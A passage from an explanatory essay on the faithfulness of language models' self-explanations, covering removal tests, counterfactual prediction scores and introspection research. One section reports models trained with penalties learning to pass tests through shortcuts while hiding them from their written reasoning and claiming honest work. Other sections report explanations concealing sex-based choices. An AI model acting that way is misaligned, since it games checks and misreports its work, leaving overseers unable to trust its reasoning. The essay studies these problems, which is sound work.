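They illustrate it with a newborn girl who has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a single great vessel leaving the heart in an abnormal position. Her mother had been exposed to lithium and had a history of alcohol problems. The question asks what further tests would most likely find. GPT-4o-mini chose a low level of parathyroid hormone, on the grounds that the baby had DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic condition that can cause all of this. It cited five concepts:

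| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | How the researchers counted it |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal facial features | Unchanged | Unused |
| Heart defects | Changed to the "double bubble" sign, which suggests a blocked bowel | Causal |
| Mother's substance use | Unchanged | Unused |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Underactive parathyroid glands | Changed | Causal |

The score is 3/5, or 0.60. The last two rows are odd because neither concept is a finding in the case as printed. DiGeorge syndrome is the diagnosis the model inferred, and underactive parathyroid glands are almost the same as its answer. It is unclear what the researchers could have removed from the baby's history.

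Across all the models and questions, only 23.3% of the cited concepts changed the answer when the researchers removed them. The average score was 0.212 for correct answers and 0.398 for incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues call this difference a correctness paradox and suggest that models often reach the right answer by a shortcut, then rationalise it with plausible medical language.

### When several findings point to the same answer

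The other 76.7% of reasons may still have contributed to the diagnoses, because a finding can play a real part in a diagnosis even when the remaining findings would have been enough without it.

This is easiest to see with a simple program whose reasoning is fully known. In a patient with typical symptoms, such as thirst and weight loss, one clearly high blood test result is enough to diagnose diabetes. Suppose the program checks three tests: fasting glucose, random glucose and HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. It diagnoses diabetes if any result is above the threshold for that test, and lists every high result as a reason.

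In the first patient, all three results are high, and the program cites all three. Removing any one of them leaves the diagnosis of diabetes unchanged, because the other two are enough to support it, so the score is 0/3. Removing all three does eliminate the diagnosis. In the second patient, only the fasting glucose is high. The program cites it, and removing it changes the answer, so the score is 1/1.

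The two explanations are equally faithful, because the program followed the same rule and reported it in the same way. Yet one gets the lowest possible score and the other the highest. The score measures whether the answer depended on each reason when all the others were still present, and a model can use a reason without its answer depending on it in that way.

The same example suggests another explanation for the correctness paradox. The first patient is easier to diagnose because three results agree. If easy questions tend to contain several clues to the same answer, models will get more of them right and also score lower on the removal test, even if their explanations are perfectly faithful. The study's results are consistent with this, since scores rose with difficulty. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 0.035 on easy questions and 0.382 on hard ones, although there were only 23 hard questions. Redundant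 clues would also produce the low scores on easy questions that Bolla and colleagues attribute to shortcuts.

They acknowledge that removing a term can leave redundant clues in place. Jacovi and Goldberg had identified the underlying problem in 2020, which is that tests that erase part of the input usually assume each part contributes independently of the others. Jacovi and Goldberg describe this assumption without endorsing it. It fits diagnosis poorly because doctors look for findings that support one another.

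Afolabi and colleagues ran a similar test in which each step of the explanation had to quote a phrase from the question. They blacked out one phrase at a time, which changed the answer in only about 10% of cases. They treat that figure as a lower bound on how much the steps mattered, because blacking out phrases one at a time misses any combined effect.

They also report that removing phrases turned wrong answers right at a higher rate than it turned right answers wrong, which they take as a likely sign of unfaithfulness. This is weak evidence, especially for GPT-5, whose rate of corrected answers is based on only the eight questions out of 100 that it had got wrong. Its overall accuracy still fell slightly when phrases were removed.

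A better test would remove the reasons in groups. Jacovi and Goldberg describe two such tests from other researchers. One removes all the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as important and measures how much the prediction changes. The other keeps only those parts and checks whether the prediction stays the same. The diabetes program would pass both tests for both patients.

### How often answers change for no good reason

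Redundancy makes the removal test miss reasons that the model used. The test can also count a reason as used when it wasn't, because models sometimes change their answers when nothing relevant has changed. Bolla and colleagues don't describe a control in which they repeated the unchanged question and counted how often the answer differed, but two of their other experiments give a rough idea of how often this happens.

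In the first, they asked every question ten times at a setting that allows random variation. In the second, GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in three ways meant to preserve all the clinical details. The table compares their figures for both with those for the removal test, model by model.

| Model | Changed after removing one cited concept | Differed from the most common answer on plain repeats | Changed after rewording |
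|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 25% | 8% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 28% | 17% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 33% | 8% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 13% | 9% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 23% | 4% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 28% | 27% | 51% |

For MedGemma and the distilled DeepSeek model, removing a concept changed the answer much more often than rewording or repeating the question did, so some of the concepts they cited clearly mattered. For OpenBioLLM, removing a concept changed the answer hardly more often than repeating the question did, and rewording changed it far more often than either, so its score of 0.28 may contain almost no information about its reasons.

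The comparison is rough because the removal test may have used a less random setting, and rewriting changes more words than deleting a term. Rewriting can also lose information. One rewritten version of the newborn case seems to have reduced the small jaw and cleft palate to "distinct facial features", and GPT-4o-mini switched to a different genetic diagnosis.

Random variation could also contribute to the correctness paradox. When a model is unsure, it is more likely to be wrong, and its answer is easier to change, whether by removing a concept or just by asking again. Across the 900 combinations of model and question, more consistent answers had lower removal scores (correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that a consistent model may have a stable shortcut rather than stable reasoning. But when a model's answers are inconsistent, a high removal score may only mean that the answer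 was likely to change anyway.

The study does support warning doctors that when one of these models lists five findings behind a diagnosis, the diagnosis might have been the same if any one of them had been absent. If a cited finding later turns out to be a clerical error, a doctor can't tell from the explanation whether the recommendation still stands.

The study also found that the lists were unstable. It measured the overlap between two lists as the number of concepts on both, divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five with one concept in common have an overlap of 1/9, or 0.11. When the same model answered the same question repeatedly, its average overlap ranged from 0.03 to 0.13, so two lists typically shared one concept or none. Different models agreed on the answer 81% of the time, but their lists had an overlap of only 0.09.

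Some of this variation could come from wording, if the comparison treated "heart defect" and "cardiac anomaly" as different concepts. More could arise because a model with eight good reasons might list a different five each time. Even so, an examiner who asks once hears only one of the many lists the model might have given, and shouldn't count two models' agreement on a diagnosis as agreement about the reasons for it.

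### Whether these tests suit self-explanations at all

Herrewijnen and colleagues go further and argue that the common tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for explanations that a language model writes about itself. They take aim at three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg had found behind such tests:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. A language model can give different answers and explanations on two identical runs, so a single run can't settle whether its explanation is faithful.
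- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, so two questions that look the same to a person may not be similar inputs for the model.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. A language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expresses it.

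The third point applies to examination questions. The collection that Bolla and colleagues used has been public for years, so some of the questions may be in a model's training data. A few remaining phrases from the newborn case might then be enough for the model to produce the memorised answer, regardless of what the researchers deleted.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also object to the edited text. A question with a fact removed looks unnatural, and a model may respond to the odd wording instead of to the missing fact, for example by refusing to answer. A more natural rewrite by another language model may contain hidden patterns that the tested model can exploit. Even asking for an explanation can change the decision, which makes it hard to study the two separately.

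These are good reasons to distrust a simple removal test, but they don't rule out testing. Researchers can repeat each question many times, measure how much harmless rewording changes the answer, and count only changes beyond that amount. They can also remove reasons in groups and use new cases that no model has seen. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend accounting for random variation and sensitivity to wording. They also accept that if an answer stays the same after its supposed reasons are removed, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. In the diabetes example, that inference would be sound only if researchers had removed all three results.

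*Walk the Talk?* (2025) uses a more careful test. It replaces deletions with realistic rewritten questions, estimates how much each concept affects the answer, and compares this with the effect the explanations imply. This is close to the Plymouth comparison of doctors' stated and tacit policies. On 30 medical questions, GPT-3.5's explanations scored 0.50 for faithfulness, and those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. But the likely range for GPT-3.5 was 0.18 to 0.77, so 30 questions were too few for a precise estimate. Concepts related to clinical tests often had a large effect on the answers, but the explanations didn't always reflect this.

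Herrewijnen and colleagues would put less effort into measuring faithfulness alone and more into finding out whether explanations help people to act. They still consider faithfulness necessary, because they think nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. But a faithful explanation can be useless to a doctor if it is too technical. A complete list of the numbers inside the network would describe how it chose doxycycline, but no doctor could use the list.

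### How training can widen the gap

Developers often train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If people or other models score the model's explanations by how good they seem, training rewards plausibility, and it rewards faithfulness only when the more faithful explanation is also the more plausible one.

A penalty meant to stop bad behaviour can have a similar effect. Suppose a model earns 1 point for taking a shortcut, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem, and an average of 0.6 for an honest attempt. The developers subtract 0.5 whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut. Taking the shortcut openly now earns 0.5, less than an honest attempt, but taking it without mentioning it still earns 1. Training can therefore push the model to leave the shortcut out of its reasoning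 rather than stop taking it.

In October 2026, Google reported that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally been applied to a model's written reasoning during a training run. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) describes the run as small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

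If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to the signs of them, 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to about 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen mentions of shortcuts decline and might have concluded that the model was improving.

The penalty is the likely cause, because in a comparable run without access to the reasoning, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training. This is still one small run, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other models.

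Developers can cause the same problem without targeting the reasoning. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a KL penalty, a common training term that discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, models learned to take shortcuts while writing in their reasoning that they were solving the problem properly. One possible explanation is that the original model's reasoning usually described an honest attempt, so the easiest way to stay close to it was to keep writing that way.

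Training can also improve faithfulness. *CRoS* used scrambled versions of models' reasoning to test whether the reasoning had a causal effect on the answer, and rewarded the models accordingly. It reports that this improved both accuracy and faithfulness. Two medical systems could therefore produce equally convincing reasoning traces even though one deserves much more trust than the other. An examiner would need to ask the developers what they rewarded and penalised, because the traces may not show it.

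## Asking what would have changed the decision

An examiner could ask the doctor in the pneumonia case, "What if he had been 80?" The doctor might reply that they would have sent an 80-year-old to hospital. That may be true, but nobody can check it, because the doctor will never meet the same man at 80, on the same Friday afternoon, with no memory of having treated him at 61. The examiner could describe an 80-year-old on paper, but the doctor has just said what they would do and will probably stick to it.

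An examiner can also give this test to a language model. The examiner records the model's answer to the question, then opens a fresh session and pastes in the same note and instructions with only the age changed. The session has to be fresh because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it too. The examiner can also run the changed case 20 times. If the model predicted that it would send the man to hospital but recommends treatment at home in 18 of the 20 runs, its prediction was wrong.

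Doctors and language models differ more on this question than on any other part of the interview. The Plymouth study comes closest to this test among the studies of doctors, but its patients were invented. That matters less for a language model, which is given both real and invented cases as text.

### What models answer when asked directly

The simplest approach is to ask the model whether a change would have mattered. *Would this change your answer?* tried this with two open models after they had answered a question containing a hint. Qwen3-8B almost always replied that removing the hint would have changed its answer, whether or not this was true. Qwen3.5-397B, which is about 50 times larger, usually replied that it would not, even when the hint had decided the answer. An examiner who asked either model about a single case might have got a correct reply, but only because the model's usual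 reply happened to be true in that case.

Open questions are harder to answer by habit. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, checked models' explanations, including their accounts of what would have changed the answer, against the models' behaviour. Their agreement depended on the model, the task and the type of explanation.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adds the requirement that the answer be minimal as well as valid. In its example, a model rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have to be different for a low rating, and the model answers with a blood pressure of 110. This answer is valid if the model does give a low rating at 110, and minimal if no smaller change would have been enough.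 "If he had been a healthy 20-year-old" may be valid, but the clinician would learn almost nothing from it about how the model rated this patient.

The researchers used very simple cases so they could find the smallest change that would alter a model's answer. They described each heart disease patient with only four facts: age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol. They asked each of seven models about all 1,936 combinations, so they knew exactly where each model's answer changed. They did the same for predictions about incomes and house prices.

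When the researchers asked only for a change that would reverse the answer, the models usually gave one that worked but was far larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 gave a change that worked every time, but on heart disease its changes exceeded the smallest sufficient one by an average of half the distance between the two most different patients in the set. In about a third of its answers, it chose a patient at one extreme of the range.

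When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would alter the decision, the models suggested changes that were too small. The changes o3 suggested worked only about 40% of the time, and no model found the exact smallest change for more than 19% of the heart disease patients. This error is more dangerous because an answer such as "at 128 I would have said low risk" sounds precise enough to act on.

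Models more likely fail because they don't try to predict their own answers than because their decision boundaries are unstable or the arithmetic is too hard. When Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording, so an unstable boundary was not the main cause. The arithmetic was not too hard for o3, which always picked the closest of four cases in a separate test. In 30 reasoning traces from a version of DeepSeek-R1, the model never explicitly asked what it would answer, and often wrote as if some other system had made the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21% to 23%.

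All seven models are now old, and newer ones may do better. But the stronger models in the study had no clear advantage over the weaker ones, so general progress won't necessarily solve this problem.

### Using an explanation to predict the next answer

A model that is bad at finding the point where its decision would change may still give reasons that help someone else predict it. A colleague who hears a doctor say "I worry about anyone over 75" can guess what that doctor will do with the next 80-year-old. An explanation's simulatability is how well it lets an observer predict the system's behaviour. Researchers first measured this with human observers, but many now use language models because they are much cheaper.

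The observer has to make each prediction with and without the explanation, because many cases are easy to predict anyway. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, and *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) both use this two-stage design. The largest study of this kind is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. It has four steps:

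1. A model receives a case, such as a description of a patient, and gives an answer and an explanation.
2. The researchers choose a second case that differs slightly from the first.
3. Another model, the predictor, sees both cases and the first answer. It predicts the first model's answer to the second case, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the second case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

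The score is the normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation) / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose predictors are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it. The gain is 0.06 out of a possible 0.20, so the NSG is 0.06/0.20, or 0.30. This means the explanation eliminated 30% of the errors. If accuracy had risen from 50% to 56%, the NSG would have been only 0.12, because the possible gain would have been 0.50. A score of 1 means the explanation made prediction perfect, and a negative score means it made prediction less accurate.

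Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The pairs came in equal numbers from seven collections, which covered heart disease, diabetes, the return of breast cancer, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. Five models, in some cases the same ones being tested, served as predictors.

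The explanations improved predictions for every model on average, with NSG ranging from 11% for the smallest Qwen model to 37% for Gemma 3 4B. For GPT-5.2, predictors' accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%, an NSG of 35%. NSG also varied widely by subject, averaging 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where some small models' explanations made predictions worse.

This result is more encouraging than those of the hint experiments, and the two are compatible. Hint experiments test for one influence that the researchers expect the explanation to omit, while this study tests whether explanations are informative on average about ordinary cases. An explanation can be informative and still leave out something important.

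### How much depends on the predictor

Part of the gain comes from the predictors less often expecting a change that didn't happen, an error they made far too often without the explanation. When the first model's answer had stayed the same, Qwen3-32B wrongly predicted a change 39% of the time without the explanation and 20% with it. A detailed, confident explanation may have this effect just by making the first model seem sure of its answer, even if the stated reasons are wrong.

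Stronger predictors also gained less from the explanation. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 79% to 84%, while Qwen3-32B's rose from 65% to 77%. An expert examiner who already knows how a system behaves might gain even less, but the study included no doctors.

A further problem is that predictors may solve the task themselves and barely use the explanation, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. In their experiments, the predictor had to guess how a small program had classified a text. The researchers chose texts so that the program was right about half of them, so a predictor who always gave the correct category would score 0.5. On several tasks, predictors scored above 0.7 after seeing only the category names, with no explanation and no examples of the program's answers, apparently because they made many of the same mistakes as the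 program.

The content of the explanation sometimes made no difference. For a program that sorted biographies into dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry", and another with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Predictors' scores averaged 0.712 with either method.

Hiding the category names created a new problem, because if "surgeon" became "Class_0", an explanation could get a high score just by revealing that Class_0 meant surgeon. Poché and colleagues recommend using several predictors, testing more cases that the system gets wrong, and adding, for comparison, an explanation that deliberately gives only the category names.

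These findings don't undermine the positive results of Mayne and colleagues, because their formula subtracts whatever the predictor could do without the explanation. If anything, a predictor that ignores explanations would make them look less useful than they are. But the findings are a good reason to treat an NSG as depending on both the model that wrote the explanation and the predictor that reads it.

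### When the explanation points the wrong way

Despite the average gain, some explanations failed badly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictors were wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the GPT-5, Claude and Gemini models they list. The label is a little harsh, because the definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right without the explanation. Some of these cases may have been hard to predict either way.

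Their clearest example is a moral dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed. The car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same choice but cited a principle of not actively causing harm.

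The researchers then swapped the sexes and changed nothing else. If the models had followed their stated principle, they would have continued straight again, but both swerved. The men died in both versions, so the two choices fit "spare the women" rather than "don't swerve".

Each model answered each version only once, so random variation could have caused either switch, though it is less likely to have caused both. An examiner who had read only the explanations would have found them thoughtful and had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

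However, these failures did not mainly involve sex or race. In the breast cancer cases, explanations were 1.8 times as likely to be highly misleading when the second patient differed in whether she had received radiation therapy. In the income cases, differences in education and occupation raised the risk, while differences in race, sex and age did not. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models' explanations mostly fail because they describe the use of relevant facts poorly, not because they hide prejudice. That seems a fair reading of the averages, but it offers little reassurance about a case like the dilemma.

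### Explanations written by another model

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same case. The table shows the average NSG for the three strongest models in each family.

| Model family | With its own explanation | With another model's explanation | Advantage in percentage points |
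|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

One pair of cases shows how a model's own explanation can help people predict its answers better than another model's explanation does. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 stressed that she had only just joined, while Claude stressed that her salary and post were low for her age and degree. In the second case, the employee had been there for three to five years and had a postgraduate degree, but was still badly paid. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Claude that she would leave. All five predictors were right about each model's answer when they read that model's own explanation, and all five were wrong when they read the other model's.

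A model's own explanation had a small advantage in every model family, too consistent to dismiss as chance. An explanation from another, well-chosen model gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit. This fits the suspicion that much of the gain comes from having any reasonable explanation of the answer, though two models that agree on an answer may also share some of their real criteria. How much of the remaining advantage reflects privileged access is part of a wider debate about models' self-knowledge.

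### Which changed cases to use

The result of such a test depends heavily on which changes the examiner tries. *Walk the Talk?* changes one fact at a time, so it is good at exposing a particular hidden influence. In one of its examples, GPT-3.5 compared two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 trials. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never sex. When the researchers swapped only the sexes, it preferred the older applicant, now a woman, 70% of the time.

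The method measures a fact's effect by how far the probabilities of the answers move when the fact changes:

effect = Σ (new probability) × ln(new probability / original probability)

The sum runs over the possible answers. If a model chooses between two options equally often, and removing a fact makes it choose one of them 90% of the time, the effect is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the probabilities don't change, the effect is 0. When a fact has several possible new values, the method averages the effect over them. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the facts' effects and how often the explanations cite them.

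In one of the medical questions, the model has to choose the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman who collapses at cheerleading practice, denies being underweight, and refuses fluids and food in hospital. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers (0.32), but the model never mentioned it in its explanations. It always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. The model answered each version of the question 50 times, so this comparison is much more reliable than one based on a single repeat.

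For these medical questions, the researchers removed facts rather than changing their values, because the meaning of a small clinical change is often unclear. A heart that pumps out 35% of its blood with each beat instead of 30% is working slightly better, but nobody can say whether the model's answer should change. Removing a fact also has a drawback, since a patient with no recorded blood pressure is not the same as one with a normal blood pressure.

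Changing one fact can also create an impossible patient. When Mayne and colleagues applied the method to their breast cancer cases, it produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's answer about her is of little use, because the contradiction may have influenced it. For the six subjects other than the moral dilemmas, they therefore took their pairs from existing records, choosing people who differed in no more than two facts.

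Changing two facts together also tests how they combine. In the invented diabetes program, removing the three high results one at a time made a faithful explanation look bad. A simulatability test avoids this problem if the program's explanation is "Any one high result is enough." An observer can then predict that the diagnosis will stand if one high result is removed but not if all three are, and both predictions count in the explanation's favor.

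Existing records don't isolate causes. If two patients differ in age and cholesterol and the system's answer changes, the examiner can't tell which difference was responsible. An examiner who suspects a particular fact influenced the decision should change only that fact. Pairs like those of Mayne and colleagues are better for learning how informative a system's explanations are in general.

The changed case should also be fairly close to the original. Mayne and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a model's explanation was that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because it weighs two grams and the pea only one. Asking whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill is a poor test of that explanation, because the observer also has to guess what weight the model would give for the bill. In their own data, the NSG for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as they allowed the pairs to differ in up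 to one, three or five facts. An explanation of a model's advice for a 61-year-old with pneumonia might help to predict its advice for an 80-year-old with the same signs, but it should not be expected to cover a child with leukaemia.

### Training models to predict their own answers

Ordinary training does little to reward models for predicting what they would have answered in another conversation. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to make these predictions. They gave Qwen3-8B questions that contained a cue, such as a hint, and asked how its answer would change without the cue. They had already run the original model with and without the cue, so they could check each prediction. When the model had only a few examples in the prompt instead of this training, it got between 14% and 18% of the predictions exactly right. After training, it got 88% right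 on questions with hints.

The trained model could have done this by memorising how the original model tended to behave. But training also slightly changed how it answered the ordinary questions, so the researchers could test this possibility. They had taught it only about the old behaviour, yet where the old and new behaviour differed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements and 63% for refusals of requests.

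This depended on a penalty that kept the model's ordinary answers close to the original ones. Without it, the model's predictions fitted its old behaviour better than its new one.

Guo and colleagues also copied the network's internal values from one question to another and measured how this affected both the model's answer and its prediction about the answer. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model they had trained without the penalty. This suggests that the prediction had come to rely on some of the same internal states as the answer.

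These results are promising, but they cover a narrow skill. The researchers trained each model on one kind of cue, with a fixed form of question and reply. A model that can predict how it would have answered without a hint may still be unable to predict what it would have done for an older patient.

*Would this change your answer?* used a much wider range of changes. An AI investigator looked for odd behaviour in replies to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misread a line of computer code in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigator renamed the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30. Models trained on tens of thousands of such results became better at predicting the effects of unseen edits, including edits to prompts from a different source. They did about as well as a stronger model that had read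 the same conversation.

Training on free-form explanations worked less well. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they made confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer, and many of those claims were wrong. Developers who want models to answer counterfactual questions reliably should probably train and test them on checkable predictions.

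### From predictions to future conduct

In all seven collections that Mayne and colleagues used, the model chose between two answers, such as heart disease or no heart disease. The scores may not carry over to real recommendations, which might include a drug, a dose, two tests and advice about when to return. The examiner would have to decide which differences count as a changed decision, and the predictor could be right about the drug but wrong about the follow-up.

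Random variation in a model's answers also limits how well any explanation can help someone predict them. If a model diagnoses heart disease in a certain patient on 70% of runs, nobody can predict a single run correctly more than 70% of the time. Mayne and colleagues estimated the best possible score by imagining a predictor who always knew the model's most common answer. For Qwen3-32B, this predictor would have reached an NSG of 78%, compared with 36% for the explanations. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91% and 35%. Random variation therefore explained only a minority of the remaining errors.

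A more basic limit is that an explanation can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about the process. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, although the network had used a different method. Both methods give the same answer to any sum the model gets right, so an observer who believed the explanation would predict those answers correctly, and changing the numbers could not reveal which method the model had used.

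Counterfactual tests are better at refuting claims about how a model reached its answer than at confirming them. If a model's explanation gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, but no realistic change of age alters the answer, the explanation is false in any sense that matters to a doctor. If the answer does change, that is evidence that it depended on age, but not evidence for any particular account of how.

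The tests provide even less evidence about knowledge and justification. On the heart disease cases, the 18 models were correct only 48% to 61% of the time, so an explanation could help an observer predict a wrong diagnosis. When models claimed high confidence, their explanations improved predictions about the next case by 12 percentage points, compared with 4.5 when they claimed low confidence. Yet their high-confidence answers were correct less often, 57% of the time compared with 68% for low-confidence answers.

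The tests give their strongest evidence about how the model will act in future, because they measure how it acts. This evidence applies to the version of the model that the examiner tested, given the same instructions and similar cases. Scores from clinical case interviews are less direct evidence of future conduct.

An examiner who can run the changed case doesn't strictly need the model's explanation, because running the case gives a better answer than any prediction. But there are too many possible changes to try them all. The heart disease records have 13 facts, and even if each had only two possible values, there would be 8,192 possible patients. The examiner can use the explanation to choose which changes to try first, and should add a few that it gives no reason to try.

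## Whether a model knows more about its decision than an outsider

Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation predicted its next answer only slightly better than another model's explanation did. Only that small difference is relevant to conclusions about how the model reached its decision.

Suppose a model recommends doxycycline for the man with pneumonia, and a pharmacist who has seen only the note and the recommendation gives the same reasons as the model. Those reasons may be good, and may even be the real ones, but the examiner has learned nothing about the model's process that the pharmacist couldn't have supplied. The doctor in the pneumonia case, by contrast, could also describe the effect of the closed X-ray department.

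This advantage is called privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates it with hunger, which a person feels and others have to infer. Whether language models have anything like this access is an open question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, lists privileged access among the field's core hypotheses.

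*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition of introspection that suits a machine. A model introspects if it can get information about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less. The condition about computation is necessary because anyone with a copy of the network could record every number in it, though that takes far more work than asking the model. The paper also gives an example that doesn't count as introspection. An experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then report a fever correctly, but so could anyone else who looked at the thermometer.

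### Whether a model predicts itself better than another model can

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict features of the answers they would give, without writing out any reasoning first. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of its continuation of the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should predict "u".

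Untrained models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common answer would. The researchers therefore trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompt. They also trained a second model on the first model's examples. If the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second model did, it must have been using something that the examples didn't contain.

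Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own answers correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model overall, predicted Llama's answers correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o was also better at predicting itself (49.4%) than Llama was at predicting GPT-4o (36.6%). Since the advantage held in both directions, it can't be due to one model simply being the better predictor. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy about Llama levelled off at around 35% after 10,000 examples.

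Binder and colleagues also tested whether the models had just memorised facts about themselves. They trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This also changed its answers to other prompts. They gave it no further training in predicting its own answers. On prompts where its answer had changed, it predicted the new answer 35.4% of the time and the old one 21.7% of the time. If it had been relying on memorised facts, it should have predicted the old answer more often than the new one.

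However, as *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out, a second model may do badly as the outsider because models from different companies differ in their training data and in how they learn. A fairer comparison would use a very similar model. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models learned to explain their own workings better than other models could explain them, even when the other models were more capable. But it also found that an outsider did better the more it resembled the model it was explaining. Some of the advantage may therefore come from resemblance, and an examiner might learn nearly as much from a similar model.

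The way a model predicts its own behavior also limits what an examiner can learn from it. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model asked for the second letter of its answer silently works out the answer, "Fuji", and then reads off the letter. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long, such as when they had to predict the name of the main character in a story they would write. An examiner could learn from such a model which drug it would prescribe, but not how or why it chose that drug.

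Models lost their advantage over outsiders when Binder and colleagues asked something closer to an examiner's question. They trained models to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway an answer. Llama predicted this correctly for its own answers 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted it correctly for Llama's answers 76.5% of the time. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* did find an advantage for hints, so the evidence on hints is mixed.

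*Would this change your answer?* used many kinds of edit to realistic conversations instead of planted hints. It trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how these edits would change their own behaviour and each other's. In both cases, the outsider predicted the model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. Both models are small, and a larger one might do better, but this is the closest anyone has come to testing privileged access on the sort of question that matters in a case interview.

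### Reporting weights that nobody could guess

An examiner wants to know both what the model would answer and which facts mattered to that answer. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report those facts. Their method was much like the Plymouth comparison of doctors' stated and tacit policies, except that they set the policies themselves, at random.

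They made up 100 decision-makers with one kind of choice each, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five features. The decision-maker always takes the option with the higher score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅

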